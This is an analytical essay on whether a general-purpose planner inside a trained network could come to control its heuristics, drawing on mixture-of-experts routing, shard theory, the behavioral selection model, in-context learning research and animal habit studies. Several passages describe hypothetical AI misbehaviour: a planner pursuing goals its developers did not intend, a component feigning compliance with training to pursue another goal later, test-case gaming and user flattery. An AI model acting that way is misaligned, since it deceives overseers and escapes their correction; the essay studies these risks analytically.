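In a mixture-of-experts model, the blocks of weights called experts can improve with use and be used more as they improve. *RouterInterp* (2026) describes how the router usually chooses among them. It gives every expert a score for each token, converts the scores into probabilities and selects the few experts with the highest probabilities. The layer's output is the sum of the selected experts' outputs, each multiplied by its probability.

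When the router does not select an expert for a token, that expert contributes nothing to the output and receives no gradient from the loss on that token. If the router picks one expert slightly more often early in training, that expert learns from more tokens and improves, which can lead the router to pick it even more often. According to *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), routers without a countermeasure usually send tokens, and therefore gradients, to only a small subset of the experts. *Hierarchical Mixture-of-Experts with Two-Stage Optimization* (2026) calls this routing collapse.

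An unused expert and a starved feature receive little gradient for different reasons. The unused expert gets little because the network never runs it, even though it might have contributed a great deal, since the error on those tokens could still be large. The successful expert only needs to have been better at the start.

Developers usually counter this with an extra term in the loss. For *n* experts, *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) gives it as

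balancing loss = *n* × (*f*₁*P*₁ + … + *f*ₙ*P*ₙ),

where *f*₁ is the fraction of selections that go to the first expert and *P*₁ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four equally used experts, each *f* and *P* is 0.25 and the balancing loss is 1. If one expert has 70 per cent of both and the others have 10 per cent each, it is 2.08. Its slope with respect to an expert's probability is proportional to that expert's current share of the tokens, so gradient descent pushes probability away from the busiest experts most strongly.

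This term does not account for whether an expert's share is justified. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the term is meant to prevent collapse and spread work evenly over the hardware. A model may do better with uneven specialisation, so a term that is too strong interferes with learning to predict text. A newer method leaves the loss unchanged and adds an adjustment to each expert's score before selection, lowering the scores of overloaded experts and raising those of underused ones.

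Collapse also depends on the design of the router. *Self-Routing* (2026) tested a router that has no weights of its own and takes its scores from the model's activations. This router tended to spread tokens fairly evenly without the balancing loss. In a small model with eight experts, adding that loss lowered the validation loss only from 2.838 to 2.833.

Routing collapse shows that gradient descent can turn a slight lead into dominance in a real network, without any component seeking it. The same research shows that developers notice this dominance and train against it. Balancing the load across experts would limit a planner contained in a single expert, because the router would have to send many of its tokens to other experts. It would do little to limit a planner spread evenly across many experts, or one in the attention layers, which process every token regardless of routing.

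## The argument that a useful planner ends up in charge

Gradient descent can strengthen a planner without letting it choose its own goals. In *Value Formation*, Ruthenis tried to explain, one step at a time, how a planner that starts out serving a network's heuristics could come to govern them. He offered a simplified model, without experiments, of an agent shaped by any process that makes only small, immediately useful changes, such as gradient descent or evolution. Set out as premises, his argument runs as follows:

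1. Fixed heuristics cannot cope with a sufficiently varied environment, so training builds general-purpose search.
2. Aiming the search straight at the training objective would discard what the heuristics know, so training lets the heuristics give it problems to solve instead.
3. Because the search is useful, training gives it more computation and a wider range of work.
4. Training improves the search's ability to work out what the heuristics are for, because this is easier than rewriting each heuristic in a form the search can read.
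5. The search begins to set its own problems, using what it has worked out.
6. The search merges the heuristics' separate goals into a few broader ones and overrules heuristics that get in the way.

The third premise would give the search only more influence. The claim that it gains control depends on the last three.

### A planner at the heuristics' disposal

Ruthenis begins with an agent whose heuristics together obtain, say, half of the available reward. His first premise is that the environment is too complex for fixed heuristics to suffice, and that training has therefore just built a general-purpose search. He assumes this premise, and lists an exact description of such an environment as an open question. The box-pushing network supports only a weak version of the premise, since that network learned to plan for a single kind of goal.

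Giving the new search the training objective as its target might not work, because the world-model may have no concept of that objective, just as Stone Age people had no concept of the genes that evolution was selecting. Even if the concept exists, much of what the agent has learned consists of tendencies to act, which the world-model doesn't contain. A search that made every decision from the world-model alone would lose this knowledge, and the agent would do worse. Connecting the search to a complicated objective might also take many training steps. Until the connection was complete, the search would contribute nothing, so gradient descent would have no slope to follow.

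Letting the heuristics use the search requires fewer changes. In Ruthenis's model, the heuristics already settle conflicts through a shared channel, where each registers how strongly it is active. Their scales can differ, so a heuristic whose strength runs from 0 to 10 always loses to one whose strength runs from 30 to 500. Training could adapt the shared channel so that the heuristics also use it to pass problems to the search.

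He thinks people show three forms of this influence. Pain makes a person think only about how to end it, so it sets the goal of their planning. Fear makes the mind flinch away from plans that involve the feared thing, which biases the planning. A sudden threat makes a person stagger back regardless of what they had planned, which overrides the plan. At this stage the heuristics control the search, because they set its goals and can override its results.

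A commenter who wrote a long critique of the post thought that training would not need a separate step to connect the heuristics to general search. The heuristics for drinking juice and drinking milk both require the agent to grab a cup, so training would tend to build one routine that serves both. As heuristics came to share more such routines, the routines would develop into general search. The heuristics would therefore have directed the search from the start.

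Ruthenis agreed that the search might originate this way, and said he aimed to show that the later steps would follow wherever it came from. But the origin affects how plausible those steps are. If the search consists of routines that heuristics share, training has shaped every part of it to take targets from outside, and would have to build extra machinery for the search to set its own.

The third premise, that the search gets more resources because it is useful, has better support from the box-pushing network's idle loops and the growth of shared pathways. But in neither case does a planner start to choose its own targets.

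### The noise in the forest

In his reply to the critique, Ruthenis illustrated the later premises with the example of a camper who hears crunching sounds nearby at night in an unfamiliar forest. A heuristic makes the camper turn towards the noise and get ready to fight without knowing why. If an animal then attacks, the camper can see afterwards that the reaction helped and can put the rule into words: if you hear sounds like these at night, be ready.

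The rule is now part of the camper's world-model, so the camper can use it to plan. The camper can avoid pitching a tent beside a waterfall, whose noise would hide an approaching animal, and can teach the rule to a child who has never slept in a forest. The heuristic alone would not have allowed either, because it becomes active only when the sounds occur or when the camper vividly imagines them, and imagining every possible scene would be a very slow way to plan.

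The camper can then ask what the alarm is for. Plausibly, it makes an ambush by a predator less likely. Once the camper is trying to avoid ambushes, they can think of precautions that were never part of the heuristic, such as checking for strange smells or watching for movement in tall grass.

Later the camper sleeps in a different forest that almost certainly contains no dangerous animals. The same sounds set off the same alarm, but this time the camper ignores it. The camper's planning has overridden the heuristic, based on a goal it inferred from that heuristic.

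In Ruthenis's model, the search does this kind of work on the whole agent. It tracks when each heuristic becomes active, which ones tend to act together, and what happens when the agent follows them. It can also run imaginary situations through the world-model and record how the heuristics respond. Once it can influence which problems it works on next, it can include a heuristic's goal in a long-term plan instead of waiting for the heuristic to interrupt.

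### Would training teach the search to interpret heuristics?

Ruthenis compares two ways training could make the heuristics' knowledge available to the search. It could rewrite every heuristic so that the search can read it, which would take many small changes to each one, or it could make the search better at working out what the heuristics do. He thinks the second is plausibly faster, though a footnote adds that this depends on the training. Long episodes, or many forward passes in a chain, give the search more time to interpret the heuristics while the agent runs.

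According to the critique, Ruthenis relied heavily on claims about what a selection process would favour, in a way that felt "sketchy". He answered that he had tried to think about which small change would help from a given starting point. His comparison of the two routes doesn't quite do that. If 1,000 heuristics needed 20 training steps each and an interpreter needed 5,000 in total, the interpreter would take fewer steps than the 20,000 for the heuristics, but gradient descent follows the current slope and doesn't compare the total steps each route needs.

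A better defence of his premise is that an interpreter helping the agent use many heuristics would receive training signal from every situation where any of them matters, whereas a change to one heuristic receives signal only from the situations where that one matters. This argument works only if even a crude interpreter is better than none. If the camper's alarm were treated as a dislike of noise, the search might select earplugs, and training would then reduce the search's influence.

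The heuristics may also be easier to read than Ruthenis supposes. According to the critique, the world-model can run them on imagined situations, so the search at least has access to their outputs. Training an agent to predict its own future could make its heuristics even more predictable. For example, an agent that planned to walk straight out of a shop but always stopped to stare at the doughnuts would reduce its prediction error by learning to expect the stop.

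Ruthenis accepted that heuristics would share a format for their inputs and outputs. But he maintained that they would not be labelled with their purposes, so the search would still have to infer these from their behaviour. The J-space in Claude is consistent with this much of his account, but Anthropic's researchers did not find any part of the model that uses the J-space to infer the purposes of the computations around it.

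### Which part directs the other

The main disagreement in the comments is over whether a search that interprets the heuristics would also come to govern them. The critique's author saw no reason for heuristics to "lose control" to the search, since broader heuristics could develop and direct the interpreting themselves, as they direct other planning.

This position is close to shard theory, an approach to alignment that looks for similarities between how AI systems learn in training and how a person learns within a lifetime. The podcast AXRP (2023) introduced Quintin Pope as one of shard theory's leading researchers. A shard is roughly a heuristic, or a group of heuristics, that pushes an agent's decisions in a certain direction in relevant situations. An agent with one shard for ice cream and another for diamonds would use the same planner for both. How much it wanted each would depend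 on the circumstances, and no part of the agent would need to combine the two into a single goal.

Ruthenis thought such an agent would waste effort, because different heuristics would control the planner from one moment to the next and undo each other's work. The alternative is an agent whose planner always serves one fixed goal, which he called a wrapper-mind. This design has been disputed at least since nostalgebraist (2022) argued against it in *wrapper-minds are the enemy*. Ruthenis argued that a wrapper-mind whose goal was the training reward could, given time, build any heuristics it needed, so it would eventually perform at least as well as any set of heuristics alone.

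That argument describes a good end state but doesn't show that gradient descent can reach it. Ruthenis himself says that training can't attach the search directly to the reward. In his reply to the critique, he proposed a way round this and said that his thinking had changed since he wrote the post. Under this proposal, training, rather than any tendency of the heuristics to merge by themselves, would lead the search to work out what the agent's heuristics are collectively good at and pursue that. Because training has already tuned the heuristics to earn reward, the search would end up with roughly the right goal, even though the reward itself appears nowhere in the agent.

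His post gives a more concrete reason for heuristics to lose influence in networks whose weights stay fixed while they run. The search can form new concepts during a run, but the heuristics cannot learn to recognise them. People's heuristics, however, keep learning and can adapt to what the planner has worked out. Further training would also restore some of the heuristics' influence over a network's planner, because gradient descent can teach a heuristic to recognise the plans it missed if those plans raised the loss.

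The two also disagreed about how the search uses a target. Ruthenis had defined the search as bringing certain quantities as close as possible to given values. The critic objected that nobody plans to buy ice cream this way. A planner told only to make sure it had ice cream within three hours might spend all its owner's money hiring friends to fetch it from different shops. The critic expected real planning to use rules of thumb, such as thinking of five options and letting the shards pick one.

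Ruthenis replied that the problem given to the search would include how long to think and how hard to try, so a familiar plan would be enough for getting ice cream. This answers the objection about absurd plans, but if heuristics decide when the search should stop and accept the plan it has, they still have considerable control over it.

### Whether any training signal would remain

Another objection in the comments is that even if the heuristics learn to use the search, training may go no further. The heuristics and the search together may already perform so well that almost no error remains, a case of gradient starvation. There would then be little gradient to make the heuristics' goals explicit or to let the search pursue them directly, so the heuristics would stay in charge.

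Ruthenis answered with the example of training someone to make other people happy. If the training takes place in one society, the person only needs to learn its norms, because following them keeps people happy enough. If training keeps moving the person to societies with unfamiliar customs, the learned norms keep failing. The person then benefits from working out what the old norms were for and using that purpose to find suitable behaviour in each new place.

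As an invented example, suppose the learned norms produce the right action 99 per cent of the time at home and 60 per cent of the time abroad, while a planner that reasons about what people want is right 90 per cent of the time everywhere. If training takes place only at home, the norms have an error rate of 1 per cent, and using the planner instead would raise it to 10 per cent. If half of the training takes place abroad, using the norms everywhere gives an average error rate of 20.5 per cent, and using the planner everywhere gives 10 per cent. Using the norms at home and the planner abroad lowers the average to 5.5 per cent.

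Changing environments therefore restore the incentive to use a planner, as Ruthenis says. But if the network can tell familiar places from unfamiliar ones, the same incentive keeps the heuristics in charge wherever they work better. In unfamiliar places, a simple rule such as copying the local people might also provide much of the planner's benefit. Training would favour interpreting the old norms only if such simple rules often failed in the new societies.

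Ruthenis did not claim that variety would give the search the intended goal. He expected starvation to set in again once the goal the search had worked out was close enough to the training objective. In a footnote, he supposed that the two agreed in 95 per cent of cases. After that, he thought, training would mostly improve the agent's ability to reach its goal, because this usually raises the reward faster than correcting the goal in the remaining 5 per cent. The search could then be highly capable and broadly in charge while pursuing something its developers had not intended.

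### How the search would merge goals

In Ruthenis's account, merging begins when the search finds that several heuristics have a common effect. Suppose one heuristic keeps one quantity steady, another keeps a second steady, and together they keep a third within a narrow range. The search may infer that both heuristics exist to control the third quantity. It then targets that quantity directly and no longer tries to control the other two.

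He gives the example of a vain man who grew up wealthy and loved expensive cars and silk pillows. As an adult, the man decides that what he values is high status. He still likes cars and pillows, but he would happily exchange them for yachts and champagne, a trade that would have made no sense to him as a child.

When goals conflict and have no common purpose, Ruthenis suggests that the search could use the strengths of the heuristics, which he assumes rise as the situation gets further from what each heuristic favours. The search would choose the plan with the lowest expected total strength. If one plan leaves hunger at 2 and fear at 6, and another leaves hunger at 5 and fear at 1, it would choose the second, because its total is 6 rather than 8. The critique's author doubted that strengths would follow such a strict rule, and Ruthenis replied that he needed only some preference for certain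 situations over others.

The result can depend on the order of events. Someone who lives where spiders are rare, and enjoys pictures of them and facts about them, may conclude that they like spiders. If they then move to a country full of spiders and find that real ones frighten them, they might decide to like spiders from a distance or try to suppress the fear. If they had felt the fear as often as the interest from the start, they might instead have concluded that spiders are quite interesting but unpleasant. Ruthenis thought a network with fixed weights might avoid this problem, because it would still have its original heuristics and could undo a bad merger and start again.

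That advantage comes with a difficulty for the claim about control. Ruthenis says the merging happens while the agent runs, without help from gradient descent. If the network's weights are fixed, the search therefore reaches the merged goal as a conclusion and leaves the original heuristics unchanged. Unless the network can store that conclusion, the search has to reach it again on the next run. He expected that only unlimited training would write a merged goal into the weights, and he thought the agent would be far more intelligent than people long before then.

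Another question in the critique was why a heuristic that favours human welfare would ever support a plan in which people die. Ruthenis answered that in an advanced agent, the heuristics would have less influence than the search's interpretation of them. He compared this to ignoring the alarm in the forest without predators. But the camper ignores the alarm because no predator is there. Doing so doesn't defeat the alarm's purpose, and the camper sleeps better, so it makes sense that training would reward the decision. Replacing concern for people with some broader principle, as the vain man replaced cars with status, changes the purpose itself. Training would reward that only if the broader principle led to better results on the training tasks, and would penalise it whenever harm to people reduced the agent's reward.

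There was little evidence from AI systems to settle this. *Value systematization*, an essay on how values might become coherent, says there were not yet any examples of AI systems explicitly reorganising their beliefs around a simpler underlying idea. It suggests grokking as perhaps the closest case. But continued training produces the change in grokking, whereas Ruthenis's search merges goals by reasoning about them.

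### Fast heuristics and goals that resist

Most of the heuristics would be worth keeping even if a planner had full control. Ruthenis notes that reasoning through a long list of learned behaviours would be far too slow in an emergency. In his reply to the critique, he predicted that a practical design would keep heuristics suited to the immediate surroundings, with a planner above them to handle unfamiliar situations and long-term strategy.

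A commenter raised a different problem by treating each use of the search as a separate process with its own goal. If a heuristic sets the search to work on one goal, and the search predicts that merging will eventually lead the agent to abandon that goal, the best plan for the goal might include preventing the merger. The same would be true of most existing goals, so nearly all the other uses of the search would work against the single tendency to merge.

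Ruthenis thought this treated brief planning tasks too much like independent agents. When the task is to escape death, the search looks for a way out of the present danger, not for a way to keep the agent wanting to escape danger next year. Training might also build in the tendency to merge before the search could work against it.

The commenter accepted that some tasks are short-sighted but argued that others cover long periods and could gradually eliminate the rest. The result might be a bargain among long-term goals, each with more influence over the period it concerns. Ruthenis replied that an agent that removed its quick, short-sighted responses wouldn't last long, and that its long-term goals would give it reason to keep them. For example, a liking for crisps is too simple to make the agent protect it, and a concern for health might favour removing it, but a stronger general preference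 for enjoying things could still keep it in place.

He conceded that merging might stop at an arbitrary stage in an AI system, as it does in people who distrust arguments for the greater good and keep to their moral rules. He also wrote in his post that heuristics able to affect the merging have an advantage over the others. For example, a heuristic might reject any line of thought which concludes that you must hate your friends. If training produces many heuristics like that, the search could do most of the agent's thinking and still be unable to revise the agent's most important goals.

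### The case against a separate goal-holder

Ruthenis's favoured plan for making such an agent safe depends on the planner being separable from its goals. Developers would train a network until the planner formed, remove all the heuristics' goals, and connect the planner to a target such as human values or a willingness to accept correction. The network would need something like a slot for a new goal.

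Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argued that training is unlikely to produce such a slot. They were mainly disputing a different argument, about how likely an AI is to deceive its developers. Belrose has described the section on inner goals as "an argument in the alternative", for readers who still accepted some of the reasoning that the rest of the essay disputed.

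The section rejects goal realism, its term for the view that an AI's goals explain its behaviour and are more fundamental than that behaviour. On the opposing view, goal reductionism, an AI learns many heuristics that become active in different contexts, and people may find it convenient to describe the overall pattern as the pursuit of a goal. If this is right, the heuristics in Ruthenis's model contain no hidden purpose for the search to find. The search could still use a summary of the heuristics as its target, so reductionism alone doesn't rule out the takeover.

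Their argument about efficiency is more directly relevant. They say that training a whole network for a task generally works better than building it out of reusable modules. They also quote Beren Millidge, who argues that a planner able to accept any goal has to retain information that is useless for its present one and forgo shortcuts that work only for that goal. This objection is strong for a network with one job, but weaker for a network that has to pursue thousands of different goals during training. Much of the extra information is then useful, and one planner that accepts many goals may need fewer resources than a separate specialised planner for each. Training would still put little pressure on the planner to accept goals it is never given.

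Belrose and Pope also argue that an explicit inner goal might explain little about what a system does. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, they imagine a hospital planning system that asks a language model for several possible plans for an operation. A trained classifier estimates how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest estimate. If there are only a few plans, the result depends largely on the kinds of plans the language model tends to produce, because the system can only choose among those it generates.

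Belrose and Pope expect that, as the number of candidates grows, the system will find plans that exploit the classifier's mistakes, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Suppose one candidate in 100,000 is nonsense of this kind and gets the lowest possible score. A batch of ten has about a 0.01 per cent chance of containing one, while a batch of a million almost certainly contains one. More search therefore makes the system worse at planning operations without making it more skilful at pursuing its inner goal of avoiding lawsuits.

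Unlike this system, Ruthenis's search plans with a world-model and can break a problem into parts. But its world-model also comes from training and also contains mistakes, and a more thorough search is more likely to find plans that appear to succeed only because of those mistakes. If training then favoured heuristics that rejected such plans, those heuristics would still constrain the search. The example doesn't show how well the search would do if it could test its plans and correct the world-model as it went.

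*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) raises a broader doubt. It discusses attempts to infer goals from behaviour and to find them in a model's internal states, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. If it is right, researchers may never agree on whether a planner has a goal of its own. But the claim about control requires only that changing the planner's target changes what the other components do, and researchers could still test that.

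### What selection on behaviour leaves open

In 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which predicts an AI's motives from what training rewards. A follow-up post, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, restates the idea in terms of cognitive patterns, meaning whatever inside the AI drives its behaviour. On this model, the patterns most likely to influence the AI once people are using it are the ones that lead to actions that cause training to keep and strengthen those patterns.

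Several kinds of pattern fit the description. One pursues reward, or continued influence, for its own sake. Another is a collection of narrower aims that happened to work in training, such as flattering the user or writing a program that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. A capable component might also do whatever training rewards to protect its position, so that it can pursue a different goal later.

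At their best, all of these patterns produce the same behaviour in training, so reward cannot distinguish them, but they could lead to very different behaviour afterwards. An AI that cheats on tests because it wants reward might pursue new ways to get reward as they become available. One that cheats through a kludge of learned habits is unlikely to pursue an unfamiliar strategy competently.

The same uncertainty applies to Ruthenis's planner. Suppose one network has a planner that has merged all the heuristics' goals, and another has the original heuristics and a planner subordinate to them. If both earn the same reward, selection on behaviour gives no reason to expect the first network over the second. Ruthenis's argument requires either that the merged goal does better on training tasks or that training reaches it more easily. His example of changing societies is meant to show that it does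 better.

The follow-up says the model's most important omission is the effect of an AI's reflection on its own motives, and that this reflection might turn out to be the dominant cause of those motives. In Ruthenis's account, reflection is decisive, because the search interprets the heuristics and merges their goals by reasoning about them. The follow-up also predicts that AI motives will keep changing after training, particularly if systems gain better memory, communicate more effectively with copies of themselves and acquire deliberate control over their own learning. Under those conditions, a goal the search worked out in one run could still direct the network in the next.

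## How training turns deliberation into habit

Training can teach a network a fast, direct response that reproduces what slow deliberation would have produced, a process called amortization. Similarly, a walker who finds a bridge closed has to plan a new route that morning, but if the bridge stays closed, the new route becomes automatic within a few weeks. Amortization works against the growth that Ruthenis predicted, because a planner that keeps solving the same problem may become unnecessary for that problem.

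### When a stored response is worth having

Suppose deliberation costs *D* each time a problem comes up, a stored response costs *H* each time, and learning that response costs *L* once. If the problem comes up *n* times, the stored response is cheaper overall when

*L* < *n* × (*D* − *H*).

With *L* = 500, *D* = 6 and *H* = 1, the habit breaks even after 100 occurrences. Repetition and a heavy penalty on time therefore favour habit. Search is better when the problem never recurs, or when the surroundings change before the habit breaks even.

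Gradient descent doesn't make this comparison. A forward pass through an ordinary transformer takes the same amount of arithmetic whether a planner or a heuristic supplies the answer, so the loss doesn't fall just because an answer took less internal work. Pressure towards habit has to come from something else. A reward may penalise delay, as in the box-pushing game, or developers may train a model to answer without writing out its working. Training can also replace deliberation without anyone intending it if the stored response is slightly more accurate.

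### In-context learning that fades

In-context learning is a model's ability to do a task using information in its prompt, without any change to its weights. It is far simpler than general-purpose search, but it also works out an answer from the situation at hand. Its competition with memorised answers is therefore a small, measurable version of the competition between deliberation and habit.

In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained networks on a task that either method could solve. Each example contained eight labelled pictures of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth picture to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each of the 1,600 characters also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorise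 the labels. To test for in-context learning, the researchers relabelled the characters 0 or 1 at random in each example. This made memorised labels useless, and guessing gave the right answer half the time.

In a 12-layer network, in-context learning rose to a peak and then faded, while memorisation slowly improved and the training loss kept falling. Earlier researchers had used the same settings but missed the decline because they stopped after 500,000 training steps, before the peak. Singh and colleagues continued most of their runs for 50 million steps.

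Another experiment compared two datasets of 256,000 labelled pictures each. One had 12,800 characters with 20 pictures of each, and the other had 1,600 characters with 160 pictures of each. In-context learning reached a higher peak and faded more slowly with more characters, perhaps because each one came up less often. This fits the expectation that repetition favours habit, as does a result with unevenly distributed characters. When a few characters were common and many were rare, in-context learning peaked later and declined slowly, but it never appeared when the imbalance was extreme.

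A penalty on large weights was the most reliable remedy for the fading. At moderate strengths it seemed to stop the fading for as long as the researchers trained the network, though the fading returned when the penalty was very strong. They inferred that in-context learning needed smaller weights than memorisation. The fading is the reverse of grokking, in which a general method replaces memorisation, but a weight penalty favours the general method in both cases. Making the network wider also slowed the fading, which suggests that the two methods were competing for capacity.

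The network was already answering every training example correctly when in-context learning faded, so it is not obvious what further training could improve. Singh and colleagues suspected that matching one picture to another always left a little uncertainty, which memorising the labels could remove. Removing it would still lower the logarithmic loss, which falls from about 0.010 to 0.001 when the probability of the right answer rises from 0.99 to 0.999. They did not run the experiment on large language models, whose training text has many rare items, which may delay the effect.

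### Rivals that share parts

*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) looked for the mechanism in a smaller network with two attention layers. Each example had only two labelled pictures before the one to identify. In one test, the researchers swapped the two labels, so that copying from the context gave one answer and memory gave the other. Early in training, the network mostly copied from the context. From about 3 million to 20 million training examples, it used both methods but relied increasingly on memory. By the end, it answered from memory every time.

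The winning method combined memorisation with use of the context. The network had memorised each character's label, but it could use that knowledge only when the label appeared somewhere in the context, though the label could be next to the wrong picture.

Both methods used the second layer to find a label and copy it to the output. They differed in the first layer, which at first passed information from each picture to the label after it and later stopped. The researchers put the second layer from the end of training into copies of the network saved earlier, and all but the very earliest copies behaved much as before. When they instead held the first layer at an earlier state, the shift towards memory stopped.

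Because in-context learning and memory shared a layer, one could help the other develop. A network trained from scratch on data that only in-context learning could solve made very slow progress. It learned quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network that had ended up relying on memory. Second layers from a network that had never had any use for in-context learning also helped, but only if they were taken between 9.8 million and 31.5 million examples into its training. Once memory had fully developed, in-context learning no longer emerged, even on data that allowed it.

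Something similar might happen to a general planner. Training could first build it from heuristics, which could then become good enough to replace it. If the heuristics were good enough from the start, the planner might never form.

Singh and colleagues captured these effects in a small mathematical model. In simplified notation, its loss is

(*E*₁ + *μ*) × *E*₂ + *α* × *C*,

where *E*₁ is the error of the in-context method, *E*₂ is the error of the memory method and *μ* is a lasting disadvantage for the in-context method. *C* measures the conflict over the first layer, and reaches zero only when one method gives up its part there. If *μ* is zero, a perfect in-context method makes the first term zero and leaves no error for memory to remove. If *μ* is 0.1, a tenth of *E*₂ remains, so training keeps building the memory method, and the conflict term then pushes the in-context method out.

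The researchers used the model to find a way to reverse the result. The network normally had to match two different pictures of the same character. When the researchers put an exact copy of the final picture in the context, matching became easier and in-context learning persisted. It also showed no sign of decline by the end of the run in a 12-layer network like those used in 2023. Familiarity alone therefore did not turn in-context learning into a habit. Memory also had to be slightly better at the task, and without that advantage the network kept the general method it had developed first.

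### Training a network to imitate a search

Developers can also turn deliberation into habit on purpose. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017) introduced *expert iteration*, a method that trains a fast network to imitate a slow search and uses the network's predictions to guide the search.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used this approach in AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) by playing against itself. For each position, AlphaZero's network gives every legal move a probability, *p*, and estimates the result of the game. The search simulates many continuations and gives each move a new probability, *π*, based on how often it explored that move. The network then learns by reducing

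(result − estimate)² − (*π*₁ log *p*₁ + *π*₂ log *p*₂ + …) + weight penalty.

The middle part makes the network imitate the search. Suppose a position has two legal moves, and the network gives the first a probability of 0.2 while the search gives it 0.7. The middle part is then about 1.19, and it would fall to 0.61 if the network also gave the first move 0.7. The next search starts from the network's improved probabilities and can improve on them, which gives the network something new to imitate. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes the process as a cycle in which planner and network improve each other.

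The search remained useful after training. AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions per second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish, the leading conventional program, and won 28 of their 100 games without losing any. Its play also improved more than Stockfish's when both had more time per move. Learned habits replaced part of the search, and the remaining search built on them. But the search chose every move only because the programmers had designed the system that way.

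The habit may also include some deliberation. Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead within a single forward pass of a chess network, so a network without an external search may still be using more than simple heuristics.

### Distilling written reasoning

In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) had Meta's language model Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions with the help of intermediate text, for instance by rephrasing the question first. For tasks with short answers, they sampled several responses per question, kept the majority answer, and discarded questions that had none. They then trained the same model to produce the remaining answers without the intermediate text.

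One task was to join the last letters of given words. The model was right 30 per cent of the time when it answered directly and 44.5 per cent when it rephrased the question first. After distillation, it answered directly with 98 per cent accuracy. Training the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised accuracy to 69.5 per cent, so most of the gain did not depend on distilling deliberation.

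Rephrasing raised accuracy from 56.1 to 77.2 per cent on questions about whether a coin was still heads up after a series of possible flips. The distilled model scored 75.7 per cent while writing fewer than half as many tokens. On trivia questions that contained a misleading opinion, it scored 81.3 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the slower method it had learned from.

Distillation did not work for complex mathematics, where the model still needed to write out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. Later methods have moved more of this reasoning from the text into the model's activations, which makes answers faster. This is only partly amortization, because the model may still be solving the problem step by step without writing the steps down.

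Yu and colleagues expected distillation to let future systems use deliberation for tasks they could not yet do well. If so, a system could stop deliberating on familiar tasks without deliberation becoming a smaller share of its total work. Whether this happens depends on what people ask the system to do next and on how it is trained, since reinforcement learning can lengthen a model's reasoning.

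### Planning and habit in brains

Animals also turn planning into habit, and experiments with rats show which of the two controls behavior when they conflict. In a typical experiment, a hungry rat learns to press a lever and then go to a tray for food. The experimenters later make the food unattractive, for example by letting the rat eat its fill, and test whether it still presses the lever when no food follows. A rat that plans should press less, because it no longer wants the food. Rats do press less after moderate training, but they keep pressing after extensive training.

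Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, explained this with a model of two controllers. One plans by predicting the consequences of each action in turn, and the other stores a single value for each action based on past reward. The brain uses whichever estimate of an action's value is more certain. The planner's estimates are more certain at first because it makes better use of limited experience, but each step of planning adds some error. The stored values take longer to learn but avoid this error, so with enough training they can become the more certain estimates.

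In an invented example, the planner's uncertainty about a two-step plan falls from 0.018 to 0.010 as training continues. The final figure includes 0.002 from incomplete knowledge and 0.004 from each step of planning. The habit's uncertainty falls from 0.04 to 0.008, below the planner's, so the habit eventually takes over. For an action one step from the reward, the planner's uncertainty falls to 0.006, so the planner keeps control if the habit's uncertainty is still 0.008.

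Daw and colleagues' simulations matched the main pattern in the experiments. Extensively trained rats still responded to a change in the food's value if they had learned two different actions for two different foods. These rats had less experience with each action, so the planner kept its advantage. Weaker evidence suggested that actions closer to the reward also stayed under the planner's control. The model predicts that unexpected changes in a task should favour planning too, because they make older experience less relevant.

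Planning survives after habit takes over. Damage to the infralimbic cortex, part of a rat's prefrontal cortex, can make a well-practised rat respond to the food's value again. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* cites this as evidence that habit normally comes to override planning, but adds that the two systems probably depend on each other in a healthy animal. In people, disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex shifted choices away from planning (Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2013, *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*).

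Habits may also control behaviour in fewer situations than the standard test suggests. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, well-practised rats ignore the food's lower value only in tests where the food never arrives. The review cites this as evidence that planning can suppress a habit, so a planner that rarely directs behaviour may still be able to intervene once the consequences are apparent.

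### Fewer decisions, but not necessarily less control

Even if amortization leaves a planner with few decisions to make, the planner can still override a heuristic whenever the two conflict. Amortization is therefore stronger evidence against Ruthenis's prediction that the planner's role will grow than against his prediction that it will control the network.

The planner may not keep its precedence, however. In the 2025 experiment with swapped labels, Singh and colleagues found that the network followed memory whenever it conflicted with the context, and that in-context learning eventually disappeared. During training, the labels in the context had always agreed with the memorised ones, so the network was never penalised for following memory over context. A planner is more likely to keep its precedence if training regularly includes situations in which a familiar response fails and deliberation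 succeeds. Those situations also keep the planner working.

Training on a mixture of common and rare problems might preserve both methods, with habits for the common ones and deliberation for the rest. Singh and colleagues saw some sign of this in their 2023 experiments with unevenly distributed characters, but only when they stopped training early. They knew of no other effective way to keep both methods in one network.

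A planner can also shape the habits that replace it. Yu and colleagues' model kept its new direct answers after it stopped producing the intermediate text, so its earlier deliberation still affected its behaviour. Mistakes can become habits in the same way. Majority voting removes occasional errors, but if deliberation gives the same wrong answer in seven of eight attempts, that answer becomes the training target. A consistent bias in a planner's choices could therefore survive in the network's heuristics even if the planner later faded.

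This gives the planner a lasting effect on other components, but little control over that effect. In both AlphaZero and the distilled language model, people wrote the program, which ran the deliberation, turned its results into training targets, and changed the weights. A planner would have much more control if it could choose which of its conclusions became habits. Whether it can depends on what the surrounding system allows it to store or change.

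## What different architectures allow a component to gain

Gradient descent can change only the weights that a network's designers have provided. If none of those weights sets how much computation a component gets or what it can alter, training can't expand either. So whether Ruthenis's prediction is possible depends partly on the network's design.

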